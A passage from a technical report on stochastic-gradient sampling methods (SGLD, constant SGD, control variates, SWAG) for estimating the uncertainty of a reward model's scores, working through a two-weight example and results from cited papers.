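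Vollmer and colleagues exactly solved a model with one weight and Gaussian data. The mean was correct at every stable step size, and the variance was the sum above divided by 1 − ελ/2. This factor is the discretisation error, and is close to 1 except in the steepest directions.

The minibatch term sets a floor on the variance. In the two-weight model, a direction measured by n comparisons has a posterior variance of 5/n. With ε = 1 and minibatches of 100, the floor is 0.005, which is the posterior variance at n = 1,000. Directions with far fewer comparisons are easy to identify, but one with 5,000 is hard to distinguish from one with 50,000.

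If the model is wrong, the floor rises. When gradients are five times as noisy as the curvature implies, as in the earlier example of people who misread, the minibatch term is five times larger and the posterior term is unchanged. SGLD is designed to sample the ordinary posterior, so it doesn't produce the sandwich covariance that Wang and colleagues prefer.

### How long an accurate run takes

Lowering ε lowers the floor but makes the weights move more slowly. In a direction with curvature λ, the weights' correlation with their starting values falls by a factor of e every 1/(ελ) steps. This number of steps, the relaxation time, is longest in the most poorly measured direction.

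Suppose the variance for completeness may exceed the posterior variance by at most 10%. The relative excess in a direction with curvature λ is εNλ/(2S), so with λ = 0.2, N = 10,000 and S = 100 the learning rate can be no higher than 0.01. The relaxation time for formality is then 1/(0.01 × 0.002) = 50,000 steps, or 500 passes through the data. In general, if κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of A and δ is the tolerated excess, one relaxation time takes

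κ/(2δ) passes.

The minibatch size cancels out because halving it doubles the gradient noise, which halves the permitted learning rate. Welling and Teh proposed a "sampling threshold" for deciding when SGLD has started to sample the posterior. This threshold is the same quantity as δ if C = A. They estimated that crossing the posterior takes about N/S steps (one pass), up to a constant, and concluded that the method is "not a silver bullet". Their estimate omits κ, which is 100 here.

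An uncertainty estimate for a reward model may not need this much accuracy. Its main purpose is to identify responses whose rewards depend on poorly measured directions. Overestimating the variance in well-measured directions by several times does little harm to this, as long as that variance stays small compared with the variance elsewhere. If the 10% limit applies only to formality, the learning rate can rise to 1, which shortens the relaxation time to 500 steps, or 5 passes.

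| | Passes per relaxation time | Standard deviation, ordinary response | Standard deviation, unusual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | – | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| SGLD, ε = 0.01 | 500 | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| SGLD, ε = 0.198 | 25 | 0.19 | 1.13 |
| SGLD, ε = 1 | 5 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Constant SGD, ε = 0.198 | 25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

At ε = 1, SGLD overstates the uncertainty of the ordinary response by a factor of more than three, and discretisation raises the estimate slightly further, to 0.39. The estimate for the unusual response is still about three times as large. Subtracting two standard deviations from each reward leaves 4.3 for the ordinary response and 3.7 for the unusual one, so the penalty favours the ordinary response, as it would under the posterior, whereas with constant SGD it favoured the unusual one.

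This is the best argument for using Langevin noise to detect unreliable rewards. Langevin noise also works equally well on the rotated features, where the diagonal preconditioner and Adam failed, because noise that is equal in all directions stays equal after a rotation. Reshuffling the data does no harm either, because SGLD's spread in poorly measured directions comes from the injected noise.

But five passes allow for only one relaxation, and a finished estimate takes longer. Wang and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that mixing takes 2/(ελ) steps for the smallest λ, or two relaxation times. Saving twenty nearly independent sets of weights would take about 200 passes at ε = 1 and 20,000 at ε = 0.01. A direction constrained only by a prior with variance 1 relaxes even more slowly, in N/ε steps, or 100 passes at ε = 1. Choosing ε this way is also hard for a real network, because the smallest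 eigenvalue that matters is unknown.

### Why a fixed learning rate fails on large datasets

A learning rate that works for 10,000 comparisons doesn't work for a million. In *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018) studied what happens when the dataset size N grows while ε, in the notation used here, stays fixed. Keeping ε fixed was standard practice, but this is easy to overlook because people usually wrote it as a step size of ε/N on the summed loss. As N grows, the posterior narrows but the minibatch noise doesn't shrink. Brosse and colleagues proved that the stationary distribution of SGLD then approaches that of SGD. For a linear regression with one weight, they also proved that the distance between SGLD's stationary distribution and the posterior does not shrink to zero.

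In the two-weight model, with a million comparisons in the same proportions, the posterior standard deviations of the rewards fall by a factor of ten, to 0.011 for the ordinary response and 0.11 for the unusual one. SGLD at ε = 1 gives 0.35 and 0.38. The threefold contrast has almost disappeared, and the result is close to the equal spread of constant SGD.

Brosse and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated logistic regression with two weights and between 100 and 100,000 examples. As the number of examples N grew, the average of the sampled weights approached the minimum with full gradients, but levelled off at a fixed distance from it with both SGLD and SGD. On Covertype, a real classification dataset, SGLD's predictions were also very similar to SGD's when N was large.

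These results don't rule out SGLD for reward models. They describe a limit in which ε/(2S) is far larger than the posterior variance in every direction, which one can avoid by lowering ε in proportion to 1/N. At a million comparisons, ε is 0.01 and the relaxation time for formality is again 5 passes. But each pass is a hundred times longer, so the total computation grows in proportion to the dataset. Brosse and colleagues reached the same conclusion for any combination of smaller steps and larger minibatches that controls the error.

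### Whether minibatches save computation

If accurate sampling takes hundreds of passes, computing the full gradient at every step might take as little compute. Without minibatch noise, only discretisation error limits the learning rate. If the excess variance for completeness is kept to 10%, ε can be 0.91, and the relaxation time for formality is then 550 steps. Each step takes one pass, so the total is about the same as the 500 passes for SGLD, and minibatches save almost no compute at this accuracy.

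Minibatch gradients do help when a rough estimate is enough. Sampling with full gradients becomes unstable at ε = 10, so a relaxation time takes at least 50 passes over the data however much error one accepts, compared with 5 passes for SGLD at ε = 1.

Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026), in *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, made this comparison for a broad class of models in which the loss curves upwards everywhere. They calculated how much computation is enough to estimate a posterior average to within an error τ. By this measure, full gradients need less computation than SGLD only if N is less than 1/τ and the minibatches are small, so SGLD is the better choice for most large datasets. They also corrected an earlier finding that the minibatch size S never affects the amount of computation. S cancels out while minibatches are small, as in the formula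 above, but once they are large enough for discretisation to limit the step, the computation needed rises with S.

This result is less favourable to uncertainty estimates than it appears, because τ is an absolute error. SGLD has its clearest advantage when N ≥ 1/τ², or equivalently τ ≥ 1/√N. The posterior's width is also proportional to 1/√N, so an error of this size may be as large as the spread we want to measure. The computation estimates also omit constants such as κ, and they give an amount that is sufficient for the whole class of models, not the minimum for any one of them. In the two-weight model, where the variances can be calculated exactly, the advantage nearly vanishes at 10% accuracy.

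### Removing the minibatch noise

A preconditioner P can speed up the slow directions. Welling and Teh described a version of SGLD in which the step is −Pĝ and the injected noise has covariance 2P/N. The covariance equation becomes

PAΣ + ΣAP = (2/N)P + (1/S)PCP.

Without the last term, Σ = A⁻¹/N solves this equation for every P. An inaccurate preconditioner therefore slows SGLD but doesn't change its target, whereas for SGD the preconditioner determined the shape of the distribution. If P is proportional to A⁻¹, all directions relax at the same rate, and 10% accuracy in both directions takes 5 passes per relaxation time. This choice of P again requires a matrix too large for a real reward model.

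Vollmer and colleagues instead reduced the injected noise to compensate for the minibatch noise, so that the total is about right. If r is the ratio of minibatch noise to injected noise in some direction, the relative excess variance in that direction is r for ordinary SGLD and r²/4 for their modified version. In the two-weight model, if we tolerate a 10% excess, the modified version can use a learning rate of 0.063 instead of 0.01, which cuts the relaxation time from 500 passes to 79. The correction needs an estimate of C. It can also reduce accuracy when the minibatches are small and the steps large. In a test with 1,000 data points and minibatches of 10, ordinary SGLD was more accurate at the larger step sizes.

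The most effective remedy uses control variates, a standard way to reduce the noise in an estimate by subtracting something that fluctuates with it. Training first finds weights θ̂ close to the minimum, and one full pass computes the gradient g(θ̂) there. Each SGLD step then replaces the minibatch gradient ĝ(θ) with

ĝ(θ) − ĝ(θ̂) + g(θ̂),

computing both minibatch gradients from the same comparisons. The average is still the true gradient. Most of the noise cancels, because a comparison that pushes the weights strongly in one direction at θ pushes them almost equally strongly at θ̂. The remaining noise is proportional to the distance between θ and θ̂.

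If we treat the loss in the two-weight model as quadratic, the remaining noise is so small that only discretisation limits the learning rate, even with minibatches of 10. At 10% accuracy in both directions, the relaxation time for formality is 550 steps. That takes 5,500 comparisons with two gradients each, equivalent to about one pass through the data, compared with 500 passes for ordinary SGLD.

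Baker, Fearnhead and colleagues (2017), in *Control Variates for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, added control variates to SGLD because several results suggested that the computation SGLD needs was still proportional to the dataset size, N. According to *sgmcmc* (2017), which describes a software package that implements the method, they showed that ordinary SGLD needs minibatches proportional to N for arbitrarily good accuracy. With control variates, minibatches of a fixed size are enough after an initial optimisation and a full pass through the data. Brosse and colleagues proved that the stationary distribution of this version approaches the posterior as N grows, and in their Covertype test it also made better predictions than SGLD and SGD.

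*Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) identifies finding θ̂ as the main computational burden. This matters less for a reward model, since ordinary training has to find good weights anyway. The larger problem is that the weights may not stay near θ̂. *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) explains that control variates reduce the noise because posterior samples typically lie within a distance proportional to 1/√N of the minimum, and warns that far from θ̂ control variates can make the noise substantially larger than it would be without them. The proofs by Brosse and colleagues likewise require the summed loss to become steeper in proportion to N in every direction. A reward model with more trainable weights than comparisons violates this condition, because in most directions only the prior keeps the weights near θ̂, and those are the directions in which the weights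 most need to move for an uncertainty estimate.

### Rare large gradients

A covariance fully describes the spread of the weights only if their distribution is Gaussian, which it may not be with small minibatches. A minibatch of 10 contains a comparison about formality only about 10% of the time, so the formality weight receives no gradient in most steps and a comparatively large one in the rest.

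Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, bounded the distance between the stationary distribution and the posterior when the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the fourth moment of the gradient noise is finite, the distance is at most proportional to the step size. If only the variance is finite, the bound is proportional to the square root of the step size, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes steps a hundred times smaller. They also constructed an example in which the noise is usually zero but occasionally very large. Making the large values rarer and larger left the variance of the weights unchanged but moved their distribution further from the one produced by sampling with exact gradients. Here, most saved sets of weights would show only the spread from the injected noise, and a few would lie far away. An estimate from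 twenty saved sets would depend heavily on whether it included one of those few.

Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, limit the damage from large gradients by fixing the length of each step. Their sampler, SGLRW, moves every weight up or down by exactly √(2ε/N), and the minibatch gradient affects only the probability of each direction:

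P(weight k moves up) = ½ − ½·√(εN/2)·ĝ_k.

One extreme gradient can therefore make a move in one direction certain, but it can't make it longer. In a Bayesian linear regression with 50 weights, the error in SGLD's covariance grew rapidly as the step size increased, while SGLRW remained stable at every minibatch size tested. SGLRW also kept working under artificial noise with infinite variance, while SGLD soon failed.

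SGLRW's fixed step length gives each weight exactly its posterior variance when the two-weight model uses its original features and the formula yields a valid probability. The variances are no longer exact with the rotated features, because the minibatch noise in the two weights is then correlated and SGLRW removes only the part that affects each weight separately.

The probability must stay between 0 and 1, which also limits the speed. At ε = 0.1, a completeness gradient just one standard deviation from zero pushes the probability to 0 or 1. Allowing for three standard deviations requires lowering ε to 0.011, almost the same learning rate that kept SGLD's excess variance to 10%, and the relaxation time is again about 450 passes. Mensch and colleagues instead clip any probability outside this range. They acknowledge that this can bias the samples, but found no serious problem in their experiments.

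## How a finite learning rate distorts the estimate

The covariance equation for constant SGD and the tuned learning rate derived from it both assume very small steps. But the tuned rate is proportional to the minibatch size (0.00198·S in the two-weight model), so large minibatches lead to large steps. Large steps increase the variance most in the directions that the comparisons measure best. In the two-weight model, this reverses the ranking of the two responses, so that the ordinary one looks more uncertain than the unusual one.

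### The exact variance

For one weight with curvature a and gradient-noise variance c, the balance behind the covariance equation is

v = (1 − εa)²v + ε²c/S,

where v is the stationary variance. If we keep every term, the solution is

v = (ε/S)·c / [a(2 − εa)].

For small ε, the variance reduces to the earlier result, εc/(2Sa). At a finite learning rate, it is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − εa/2). Once εa exceeds 1, each step overshoots the minimum. As εa approaches 2, each step moves the weight almost as far to the other side of the minimum, so the noise accumulates and the variance grows without limit.

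Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved the matrix version:

ΣA + AΣ − εAΣA = (ε/S)C.

The third term is the one that the small-step equation leaves out. The result is exact for a quadratic loss and doesn't require Gaussian noise, only noise with a finite covariance. If C = A, the variance along each eigenvector of the Hessian is

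(ε/S)/(2 − εa),

where a is now the eigenvalue. The variance is therefore no longer equal in every direction, but it is largest where the curvature is highest, the opposite of the posterior.

Liu and colleagues checked the formula by running SGD 10,000 times on a one-weight quadratic loss and measuring the variance of the weight after 1,000 steps. The exact formula matched the measured variance at every stable learning rate. The small-step formula was acceptable only for εa below 1 and did not predict the divergence at εa = 2. In a linear regression with 1,000 examples and minibatches of 100, the exact formula was again much closer, though it slightly overestimated the variance with two weights, which they attributed to approximating C as proportional to A.

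### A reversed ranking

In small-step theory the covariance depends only on the ratio ε/S, so doubling the learning rate and the minibatch size together leaves it unchanged. The table shows the excess of a weight's exact variance over the small-step prediction in the two-weight model, with ε/S held at its tuned value of 0.00198.

| Minibatch size | Learning rate | Excess, completeness | Excess, formality | Standard deviation, ordinary response | Standard deviation, unusual response |
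|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.127 | 1.3% | 0.01% | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| 600 | 1.19 | 13% | 0.1% | 0.168 | 0.161 |
| 2,048 | 4.06 | 68% | 0.4% | 0.204 | 0.163 |
| 4,096 | 8.11 | 429% | 0.8% | 0.362 | 0.174 |

The posterior standard deviations are 0.11 and 1.12. The ranking reverses at a minibatch size of about 200, and SGD diverges at about 5,050.

Rescaling the variances cannot fix this, because multiplying both by the same constant leaves their order unchanged. A stronger uncertainty penalty makes the problem worse. The unusual response has a reward of 6 and the ordinary one 5, so with minibatches of 2,048, subtracting k standard deviations from each reward leaves the unusual response ahead by 1 + 0.04k, which grows with k.

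One could in principle correct each direction separately by estimating its curvature from its excess variance, but the excess can be too small to measure reliably. For formality it is only 0.4%, which is about the size of the sampling error in a variance estimate even with 120,000 independent sets of weights. The method would also need C to equal A almost exactly, because a 1% difference between them would have a larger effect than the curvature.

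Retuning doesn't help much either. Liu and colleagues derived the learning rate that minimises the KL divergence from the posterior for finite steps. Their formula also accounts for minibatches drawn without repeats, which lowers the noise variance by a factor of (N − S)/N. For minibatches of 2,048, it gives a rate of 3.03 instead of 4.06. The standard deviations are still in the wrong order, at 0.145 for the ordinary response and 0.125 for the unusual one.

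Momentum is more effective. With a momentum fraction of m, the variance when C = A becomes

(ε/S) / [(1 − m)(2 − εa/(1 + m))].

With m = 0.9 and a learning rate ten times lower, the excess for completeness at S = 2,048 falls from 68% to 2%, and the two responses have standard deviations of 0.159 and 0.161. Other remedies are to use smaller minibatches or to lower ε until εa is below 0.18 in the steepest direction, which keeps the excess under 10%. Finding a in that direction, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, takes far less memory than storing the Hessian. However, these remedies only restore the equal spread of small-step SGD, which already fails to identify the unusual response.

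The tuned rate may also be unstable in a model with very uneven curvature. At that rate, and with C = A, εa equals 2S/N times the ratio of a to the average eigenvalue, so SGD is stable only if the steepest direction has less than N/S times the average curvature. In the two-weight model, the steepest direction has about twice the average curvature, which is why SGD stays stable with such large minibatches. With 100,000 comparisons and a direction 1,000 times steeper than average, SGD would diverge at a minibatch size of 100.

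### Noise that varies with position

So far C has been a fixed matrix, but the gradient noise changes as the weights move. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, worked out the effect exactly for linear regression with Gaussian features and labels that contain random errors of variance σ². The average noise covariance of a minibatch is then

(1/S)[σ²A + AΣA + Tr(AΣ)A].

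The last two terms depend on Σ, so the spread of the weights adds noise, and this noise spreads the weights further. With one feature the stationary variance is

v = (ε/S)·σ² / [2 − εa(1 + 2/S)].

SGD on single examples (S = 1) therefore has infinite variance once εa reaches 2/3, rather than 2. With minibatches of 64 the threshold is 1.94, so the correction matters mainly for very small minibatches. The correction also makes ε and S affect the variance separately. Ziyin and colleagues use this to explain why scaling the learning rate with the minibatch size stops working at both extremes.

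When a model has many weights, part of the extra noise increases all variances by the same factor. For small steps at the tuned learning rate, this factor is about 1/(1 − D/N), where D is the number of weights. The derivation assumes N is much larger than D, so the factor is close to 1 wherever the formula applies. In the two-weight reward model, the extra noise is at most 0.02% of the total, because all comparisons of the same kind have the same feature difference and their gradients change together.

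Noise also depends on how well the model fits its training data. For squared-error losses, Ziyin and colleagues found that it contains a term proportional to the training loss and disappears if the model fits every example perfectly. A Bradley-Terry loss never reaches zero, but the effect is similar. Suppose a large reward model has nearly memorised its comparisons and gives every recorded choice a probability of 99%. Each comparison then contributes 0.01², or 0.0001, to C and about 0.01 to A (both times the squared feature difference). The noise is about a hundredth of what the curvature implies, so the standard deviations from constant SGD are a tenth as large. The uncertainty estimate would fall because the model had memorised the data, without any new comparisons.

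Noise that grows with distance can also produce heavy tails, meaning that the weights occasionally move very far from the minimum. For linear regression with one weight, Ziyin and colleagues estimate that the tail follows a power law with index

β = 2S/(εa) − S.

Moments of order β and above are infinite. Outliers are common below β = 4, and the variance becomes infinite at β = 2. The small-step theory gives β = 2S/(εa) + 1, so it always predicts thinner tails. Applied to completeness in the two-weight model at the tuned rate, the formula gives β = 5,050 − S, or about 3,000 with minibatches of 2,048, which makes the distribution practically Gaussian. A reward model should have thinner tails than a linear regression, at least if its rewards are linear in the weights, because the gradient from one comparison then can't exceed the feature difference, however far the weights have moved.

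### A shift in the average weights

If the loss is not quadratic, the weights also generally fluctuate around a point other than the minimum. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that constant SGD has a unique stationary distribution on smooth losses that curve upwards everywhere, provided the learning rate ε is below the stability limit. They also showed that the mean of this distribution is at the minimum for a quadratic loss, but for other losses it generally differs from the minimum by an amount proportional to ε.

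A short calculation gives the size of the shift. In a stationary distribution the average gradient must be zero, or the average weights would keep moving. For one weight, expanding the gradient around the minimum gives

a·(shift) + ½L‴v ≈ 0, so shift ≈ −L‴v/(2a),

where L‴ is the third derivative of the loss. For each weight in the two-weight model, L‴/a = 1 − 2p = −0.46, and the shift is 0.23v. At the tuned rate this is about 0.0002, which is negligible next to a standard deviation of 0.031.

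Dieuleveut and colleagues remove most of the shift with Richardson-Romberg extrapolation, a standard technique in numerical analysis. They run SGD at two learning rates, ε and 2ε, and average the weights of each run. The second average has twice the shift of the first, so

2 × (average at ε) − (average at 2ε)

cancels the part proportional to ε and leaves an error proportional to ε². The two runs can take place in parallel, but the combined estimate is slightly noisier. *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with the Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* (2024) adds error bounds for runs of finite length, with a learning rate of 1/√n for n steps.

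This extrapolation helps find the minimum, which was the aim of Dieuleveut and colleagues, but it doesn't help estimate uncertainty. The posterior mean also differs from the minimum, and the same formula gives the difference, because the average gradient over the posterior is also zero. The posterior variance for formality is 0.05, so its posterior mean is about 0.012 above the minimum. A sampler should reproduce that shift. Extrapolating the variance would be even worse. SGD settles on a single point as ε goes to zero, so the extrapolated variance would be close to zero for every response.

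### Tuning with the exact equation

Wang and colleagues wanted to use SGD for uncertainty estimates with minibatches of 1 to 10% of the data, where the steps are too large for continuous-time theory. Earlier exact results were not enough, because they either left the noise covariance unspecified or assumed that the model was correct. Wang and colleagues instead approximate the loss of each example by its own quadratic around the trained weights. If Aₙ is the Hessian for example n, and the prior is too broad to matter, the average noise covariance of a minibatch is

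(1/S)[C + (1/N)·Σₙ AₙΣAₙ − AΣA],

where Σₙ means a sum over examples. The new terms describe how the examples' gradients move apart as the weights move. Drawing minibatches without repeats multiplies the whole expression by (N − S)/(N − 1). Together with the exact covariance equation, this connects Σ to the preconditioner P without assuming that people behave as the model predicts.

Their tuning procedure has four steps:

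1. Fit the model to a subsample of the data.
2. Estimate the Hessian and the gradient covariance there, and combine them into the sandwich covariance.
3. Solve numerically for the preconditioner P that gives SGD this covariance.
4. Run SGD with P and save the weights.

With up to 50 weights, solving for P took at most a few milliseconds, less than 0.3% of the sampling time. But as with the earlier preconditioners, if the reward is roughly linear in the weights, anyone who has the matrix from the second step could skip the SGD run.

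Wang and colleagues compared this procedure with small-step tuning on four regression problems. Two had 50 weights and 5,000 simulated examples: the linear regression with uneven noise and outliers mentioned earlier, and a Poisson regression, which predicts counts. The other two used Boston house prices and the credit records of 1,000 German loan applicants. The table gives the error in the covariance relative to the size of the sandwich covariance, for minibatches of 16 examples and of 10% of the data.

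| | Small-step, 16 | Exact, 16 | Small-step, 10% | Exact, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated linear regression | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.975 | 0.672 |
| Boston house prices | 0.247 | 0.337 | 0.589 | 0.352 |
| Simulated Poisson regression | 0.207 | 0.208 | 0.230 | 0.211 |
| German credit | 0.132 | 0.157 | 0.191 | 0.154 |

Exact tuning has no advantage with minibatches of 16. With larger minibatches, its average error is lower on all four problems, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap on both Poisson regressions. The largest improvement is on the simulated linear regression, but the error there is still large (0.67), and calibration barely changes (0.174 against 0.179). On the Boston data, the exact posterior has an error of 0.358, about the same as exact tuning.

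A correction that assumes the wrong noise can be less accurate than no correction. Wang and colleagues also tuned SGD with Ziyin and colleagues' linear-regression formula, which assumes a correct model. The covariance error was above 0.99 on the simulated regression and over ten million on the Boston data. Assuming constant noise with C = A gave errors of 0.98 or more on the credit data. The same problem could arise in reward models, where C and A also differ.

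The method succeeds more clearly at predicting the covariance of plain SGD at a given learning rate. In the simulated Poisson regression, its error at ε = 0.1 was 0.030, compared with 0.237 for the small-step theory. At ε = 0.5, the errors were 0.202 and 0.545, respectively.

### From regressions to networks

The only network Wang and colleagues tested had two hidden layers, with two and three units, and predicted the progression of diabetes. All the theories they compared performed similarly at low learning rates. At higher rates, the small-step theory became inaccurate, while the new equation still predicted the covariance well. This is encouraging evidence that the equation doesn't depend on a convex loss, but the network had only a few dozen weights. The experiment also tested only whether the theory predicted the spread of SGD, not whether that spread was a good estimate of uncertainty.

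Their error bounds don't cover networks, because they require a loss that curves upwards in every direction. The bounds also grow in proportion to the number of weights. For plain SGD, large minibatches can compensate for this growth if N·S is much larger than D, which might be true for some reward models. The tuning procedure would still need too much memory.

Networks also have symmetries that a regression lacks. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) studies models whose output stays the same when one group of weights is multiplied by a number and another group is divided by the same number. The simplest example predicts y as u·w·x, so its output depends on the weights only through the product uw. Such symmetries occur in the attention layers of transformers and in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that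 trains two small matrices and adds their product to a fixed one.

In the simple model, SGD's noise gradually makes u and w equal in size instead of moving them among all the equivalent settings, and u² − w² then stays at zero. But the posterior gives some probability to every combination of u and w, so the KL divergence between SGD's distribution and the posterior is infinite. The paper concludes that SGD is inappropriate for approximating the posterior when a model has such symmetries.

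An infinite divergence need not make estimates of reward uncertainty wrong, because moving between equivalent parameter settings doesn't change any reward. A sampler that misses this movement therefore misses no reward uncertainty that a policy could exploit. Langevin noise does produce the movement, which can make training unstable. In the simple model, the curvature at the minimum is proportional to u² + w². Going from u = w = 1 to u = 4 and w = ¼ leaves every prediction the same but makes the curvature about eight times larger, so a learning rate that was stable before may now be too large.

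The distribution of the product uw matters more, because it determines the predictions. It isn't Gaussian, and its most probable value depends on the learning rate. If x has variance 1, the true slope is 1 and the errors in y also have variance 1, the paper's formula gives a most probable value of about 1 − 3ε/S. At ε/S = 0.002 that is 0.006 too low, roughly a tenth of the standard deviation. The spread can also shrink as the noise increases. Above ε/S = ⅓ in this example, both weights collapse to zero and stop varying, so the model would appear certain even though it had lost everything it had learned. That threshold is far above the tuned rate in the two-weight model, and the analysis assumes small steps, so it is a more reliable guide to how networks might fail than to the learning rate at which they would.

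## Whether a fine-tuned reward model reaches the stationary distribution, and at what cost

The covariances of constant SGD and SGLD describe weights that have reached a stationary distribution. Ordinary fine-tuning stops long before the weights do so in poorly measured directions, so sampling requires a further phase of training at a constant learning rate. In the two-weight model, this phase is far longer than the fine-tuning. Each saved set of weights also adds to the computation needed to score a response.

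### Where ordinary training stops

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, turned the open language model Gemma 2 9B into a reward model with a fairly standard recipe. They made one pass through about 77,000 comparisons in batches of 64, or about 1,200 updates. The learning rate rose to 2 × 10⁻⁶ over the first 3% of the run and then fell along a cosine curve. A falling learning rate helps to find good weights by reducing the effect of gradient noise, but it also brings the weights to a stop, so they never fluctuate around the minimum with a stable covariance.

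A constant learning rate doesn't by itself guarantee that a run reaches the stationary distribution. Mandt and colleagues divide a run of constant SGD into three phases. SGD first searches for a region of low loss, then moves fairly directly toward its minimum, and only then begins to sample from the stationary distribution. Some directions in weight space can reach the third phase while others are still in the second.

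Suppose both weights in the two-weight model start at zero, and SGD makes one pass at the tuned learning rate of 0.198 with minibatches of 100. The completeness weight reaches about 0.98, close to its final value of 1, but the formality weight reaches only 0.045. During a second pass, the formality weight would move by about another 0.04 because it is still far from the minimum, and this is about five times its random movement. The formality weights saved during that pass would differ mostly because training was unfinished, and the size of the difference would depend on how far the weight still was from the minimum.

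Starting from the minimum removes this drift but not the delay. After t steps, the variance of a weight over many repeated runs is

v(t) = v∞·(1 − e^(−2ελt)),

where v∞ is its stationary variance and λ the curvature. After one pass, the completeness weight has almost all of its stationary variance and the formality weight has 8%.

A developer with a single run captures even less of the stationary variance. They can measure the spread of the saved weights only around the run's own average, and a slow weight stays close to that average for the whole pass. The measured variance is therefore about 1.3% of the stationary variance for formality and 62% for completeness. The standard deviation of the reward difference is then 0.12 for the ordinary response and 0.03 for the unusual one. This makes the unusual response look four times as certain as the ordinary one, although it is ten times as uncertain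 under the posterior.

The formality weight relaxes over about 25 passes. Collecting twenty nearly independent sets of weights, spaced two relaxation times apart, would take 1,000 passes, compared with about 200 for SGLD at ε = 1, and the sets would show only the equal spread of plain SGD. In the tests by Mandt and colleagues, SGLD also came much closer to the posterior than constant SGD on two of the three datasets, with a KL divergence of 2.9 nats on the wine data and 4.5 on the protein data. It did worse on the skin data, where its divergence was 0.91 nats, about twice that of constant SGD.

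### At most one independent sample per pass

A better sampler could shorten the run, but Mandt and colleagues argue that it would still need at least one pass per independent sample. The average of M independent posterior samples estimates the minimum θ* with covariance A⁻¹/(NM). If a sampler needed only d single-comparison gradients per sample, with d smaller than N, it would reach this covariance after dM gradients. But Polyak and Juditsky showed in 1992 that, if C = A, a method that learns about the loss only through noisy gradients can't achieve a covariance smaller than A⁻¹/(dM) with that many gradients. This bound is larger than A⁻¹/(NM), so such a sampler can't exist, and twenty independent samples take at least twenty passes.

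The limit is a best case that assumes a quadratic loss and a correct model. In the two-weight model, plain SGD misses it by a factor of 50 because the formality weight relaxes so slowly. There are two ways around the limit. The argument for it doesn't cover control variates, which use a full pass at the start as well as noisy gradients. The limit also applies only to samples from the exact posterior, and a wider distribution takes less work to sample.

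### Flat directions

The theory behind all these figures assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, an online article, summarises the usual finding that most Hessian eigenvalues in large networks are close to zero, with a long tail of large positive ones and a short tail of negative ones. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards in that direction, so the weights are not at a minimum and have no stationary distribution there. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the direction is degenerate, and the quadratic approximation does not show how far the weights can move before the loss rises.

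Replacing the formality weight in the two-weight model with w² produces a degenerate direction if people are indifferent to formality, so that the best value of w is 0. The average loss near this point rises as 0.00125w⁴, whose second derivative at zero is zero. With 10,000 comparisons, the posterior for w is proportional to e^(−12.5w⁴), which has a standard deviation of 0.31. A response that is five units more formal than the reference should then have a reward uncertainty of about 0.52 from this weight alone.

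Neither Gaussian method gives this value. A Laplace approximation divides by a curvature of zero, so its variance is infinite unless a prior limits it. Constant SGD gives a variance of zero. This is because, by the chain rule, every comparison's gradient contains a factor of 2w, so no comparison can move the weight at w = 0. Even at w = 0.1, random movement over a whole pass changes w by only about 2%. SGLD keeps moving because its added noise doesn't depend on w. A product of two weights, as in LoRA, behaves the same way when both are near zero.

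*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* describes simulations with one or two weights in which the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian near a minimum. In one, the minima form a line, and the loss around it is so flat that the noise vanishes on the line. SGD approached the line and stopped away from its flattest point, although there was no barrier in between, whereas the posterior concentrated around that point as the data accumulated. In another, the loss curved upwards on either side of the line, so noise kept pushing the weights off it. The gradient then carried them towards the flattest point, and their distribution therefore resembled the posterior, at least qualitatively.

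These simulations show how sampling can fail, but not how often it fails in a reward model. The simulated models are linear in their input data, and according to the article, large language model training usually ends before convergence, often near saddle points rather than at minima.

### Why one run stays in one region

A large network may have many separate regions of low loss, and its posterior would include all of them, but a single run normally stays in one. Mandt and colleagues note that the time to cross the barrier between two minima is typically exponential in the barrier's height. If one barrier takes 1,000 steps to cross, a barrier twice as high takes roughly a million. In the simulations of *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, the learning rate and the sharpness of the starting minimum affected escape more than the barrier's height did. When both minima were degenerate, no run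 escaped.

This stability helps Mandt and colleagues' analysis because it keeps the weights where the quadratic approximation holds. But it limits the uncertainty estimate, because samples from one region can't show how differently a model with weights in another region would score new text. Separate training runs can land in different regions, which gives ensembles an advantage that extra passes in the same run can't easily match.

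### SWAG

The best-known practical version of constant-rate sampling is SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian). Maddox, Izmailov and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. After ordinary training, the developer continues SGD at a constant learning rate and saves the weights from time to time, usually once per pass. SWAG then fits a Gaussian to them:

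- The mean is the average of the saved weights. Using this average alone as the model is called stochastic weight averaging (SWA).
- The covariance is ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank). Σ_diag contains the variance of each weight separately. Σ_low-rank contains the correlations, estimated from the last few saved sets.

Sampling new sets of weights from this Gaussian takes very little extra computation. SWAG stores only the mean, the variances and a few sets of deviations instead of a full covariance matrix.

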